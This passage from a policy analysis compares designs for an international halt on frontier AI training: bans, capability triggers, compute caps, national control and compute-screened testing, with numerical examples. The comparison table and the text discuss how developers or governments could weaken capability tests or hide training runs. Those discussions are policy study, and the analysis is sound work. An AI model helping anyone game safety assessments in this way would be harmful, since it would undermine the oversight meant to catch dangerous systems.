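A ban on all new frontier training would remove arguments about exemptions and about whether a particular model was safe enough. It would still need a definition of frontier training, and most definitions would use compute. The simplest version would require owners to switch off their AI chips. Inspectors can check whether chips are off much more easily than they can tell permitted from prohibited work, but people would lose the use of existing models, and the ban would still miss hidden chips.

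A ban also postpones the disputed finding until countries consider lifting it. MIRI's conditions for lifting its restrictions might include years of successfully making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. Someone would have to decide when researchers had met those conditions. A follower that expected to fall behind again could keep asking for more evidence, while a leader could declare the problem solved too early. If lifting the ban required both countries' consent, either could prolong it indefinitely, though either could also withdraw from the agreement.

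### The case for keeping capability triggers

A capability trigger depends on whether a model has a dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model that can explain clearly how to make a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A capability test could find such a model even if the developer used so little compute that a compute cap would miss it.

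A capability trigger would also allow harmless training. When MIRI wrote its proposal, it believed that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the sense it cares about, so its cap would have prohibited many runs that it considered safe. MIRI chose this deliberately as a precaution, but people who doubt that superintelligence is near have little reason to accept it and would find a capability trigger easier to support.

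Support for that argument is still limited. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes growing interest in thresholds around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but says it is still unclear which would be appropriate. Governments may agree to the general idea of a trigger because it lets them postpone the hard choices. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

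### Leaving the decision to national governments

A third position is that each country should decide for itself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, its representative invoked sovereignty and told the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel only gives advice, and her argument applies more strongly to a body that could stop training.

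National control has advantages. A government can compel its own companies to cooperate and can examine secret models without showing them to a rival. It can also answer to its voters for the level of risk it accepts, and a cautious government can act without waiting for an international vote.

The main objection is that each government would judge its own firms while fearing that others were being lenient with theirs. Suppose models in both State A and State B have crossed the threshold, and each government's institute reports 60 percent of real crossings at home, as State A's did in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, both countries halt 36 percent of the time, neither halts 16 percent of the time, and only one halts the remaining 48 percent of the time. A government that expects this has good reason to be lenient too. Spain's representative gave a broader reply at the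 same UN meeting, saying that AI requires governance "that no State can build by itself".

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What can be manipulated | Who can do it | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Tests, elicitation, choice of models and the finding | Developers, and governments that influence the assessor | Often low, because weak testing looks like honest error |
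| Compute cap | Counting rules, exemptions, revisions and hidden runs | States with a veto, and developers | High for vetoes, low for hidden chips and better algorithms |
| Unconditional ban | The start date, the definition of frontier training and the decision to end the ban | Developers finishing a run, and states whose consent is needed to end it | High for dates and votes, low for secret training |
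| National control | The standard of evidence and every later step | Each government, under pressure from its firms | Low to other countries |
| Compute screen, then capability test | Runs kept just below the screen, and the tests | Developers, and governments that influence the assessor | Fairly high for declared compute, lower for the tests |

### Using compute to choose what to test

The last design uses compute to decide which models the assessor tests, and capability to decide which of them trigger a halt. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty takes this approach. Ansari likewise considers compute thresholds useful for initial screening but not sufficient by themselves.

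Suppose developers plan 1,000 training runs, of which 100 would produce models past the capability threshold. A compute limit covers 300 runs, including 90 of those 100. As in the earlier examples, tests miss 20 percent of the models past the threshold and give false alarms for 10 percent of the others.

| Rule | Models tested | Crossings stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit every run above the compute limit | 0 | 90 | 210 |
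| Test every model | 1,000 | 80 | 90 |
| Test only models above the compute limit | 300 | 72 | 21 |

The cap stops 18 more dangerous models than the combination, but also 189 more harmless ones, so it is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than 10.5 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The case for the cap gets stronger as the parties' trust in the tests falls. If developers manipulate the tests so that they detect only 40 percent of crossings, the combination stops 36 dangerous models, and the cap is better whenever missing a dangerous model is more than 3.5 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

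If a compute threshold determines which models are tested, lowering it as algorithms improve leads to more tests rather than more halts, so states have less to gain from resisting the change. The assessor could also test a random sample of models below the threshold to discourage developers from staying just under it.

A fixed upper cap would limit the damage from a corrupted finding. MIRI's draft has part of this structure, since officials can test models in the monitored range and pause training if they see "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A less restrictive agreement could test large models at intervals during training and prohibit any run more than five times the size of the largest so far. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a state that hid a threshold crossing could keep scaling up for about a year before it reached the cap. Better algorithms could still make its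 models more capable after that, so the parties would have to lower the cap over time. That would bring back the veto problem, but a government would have to block the change openly.
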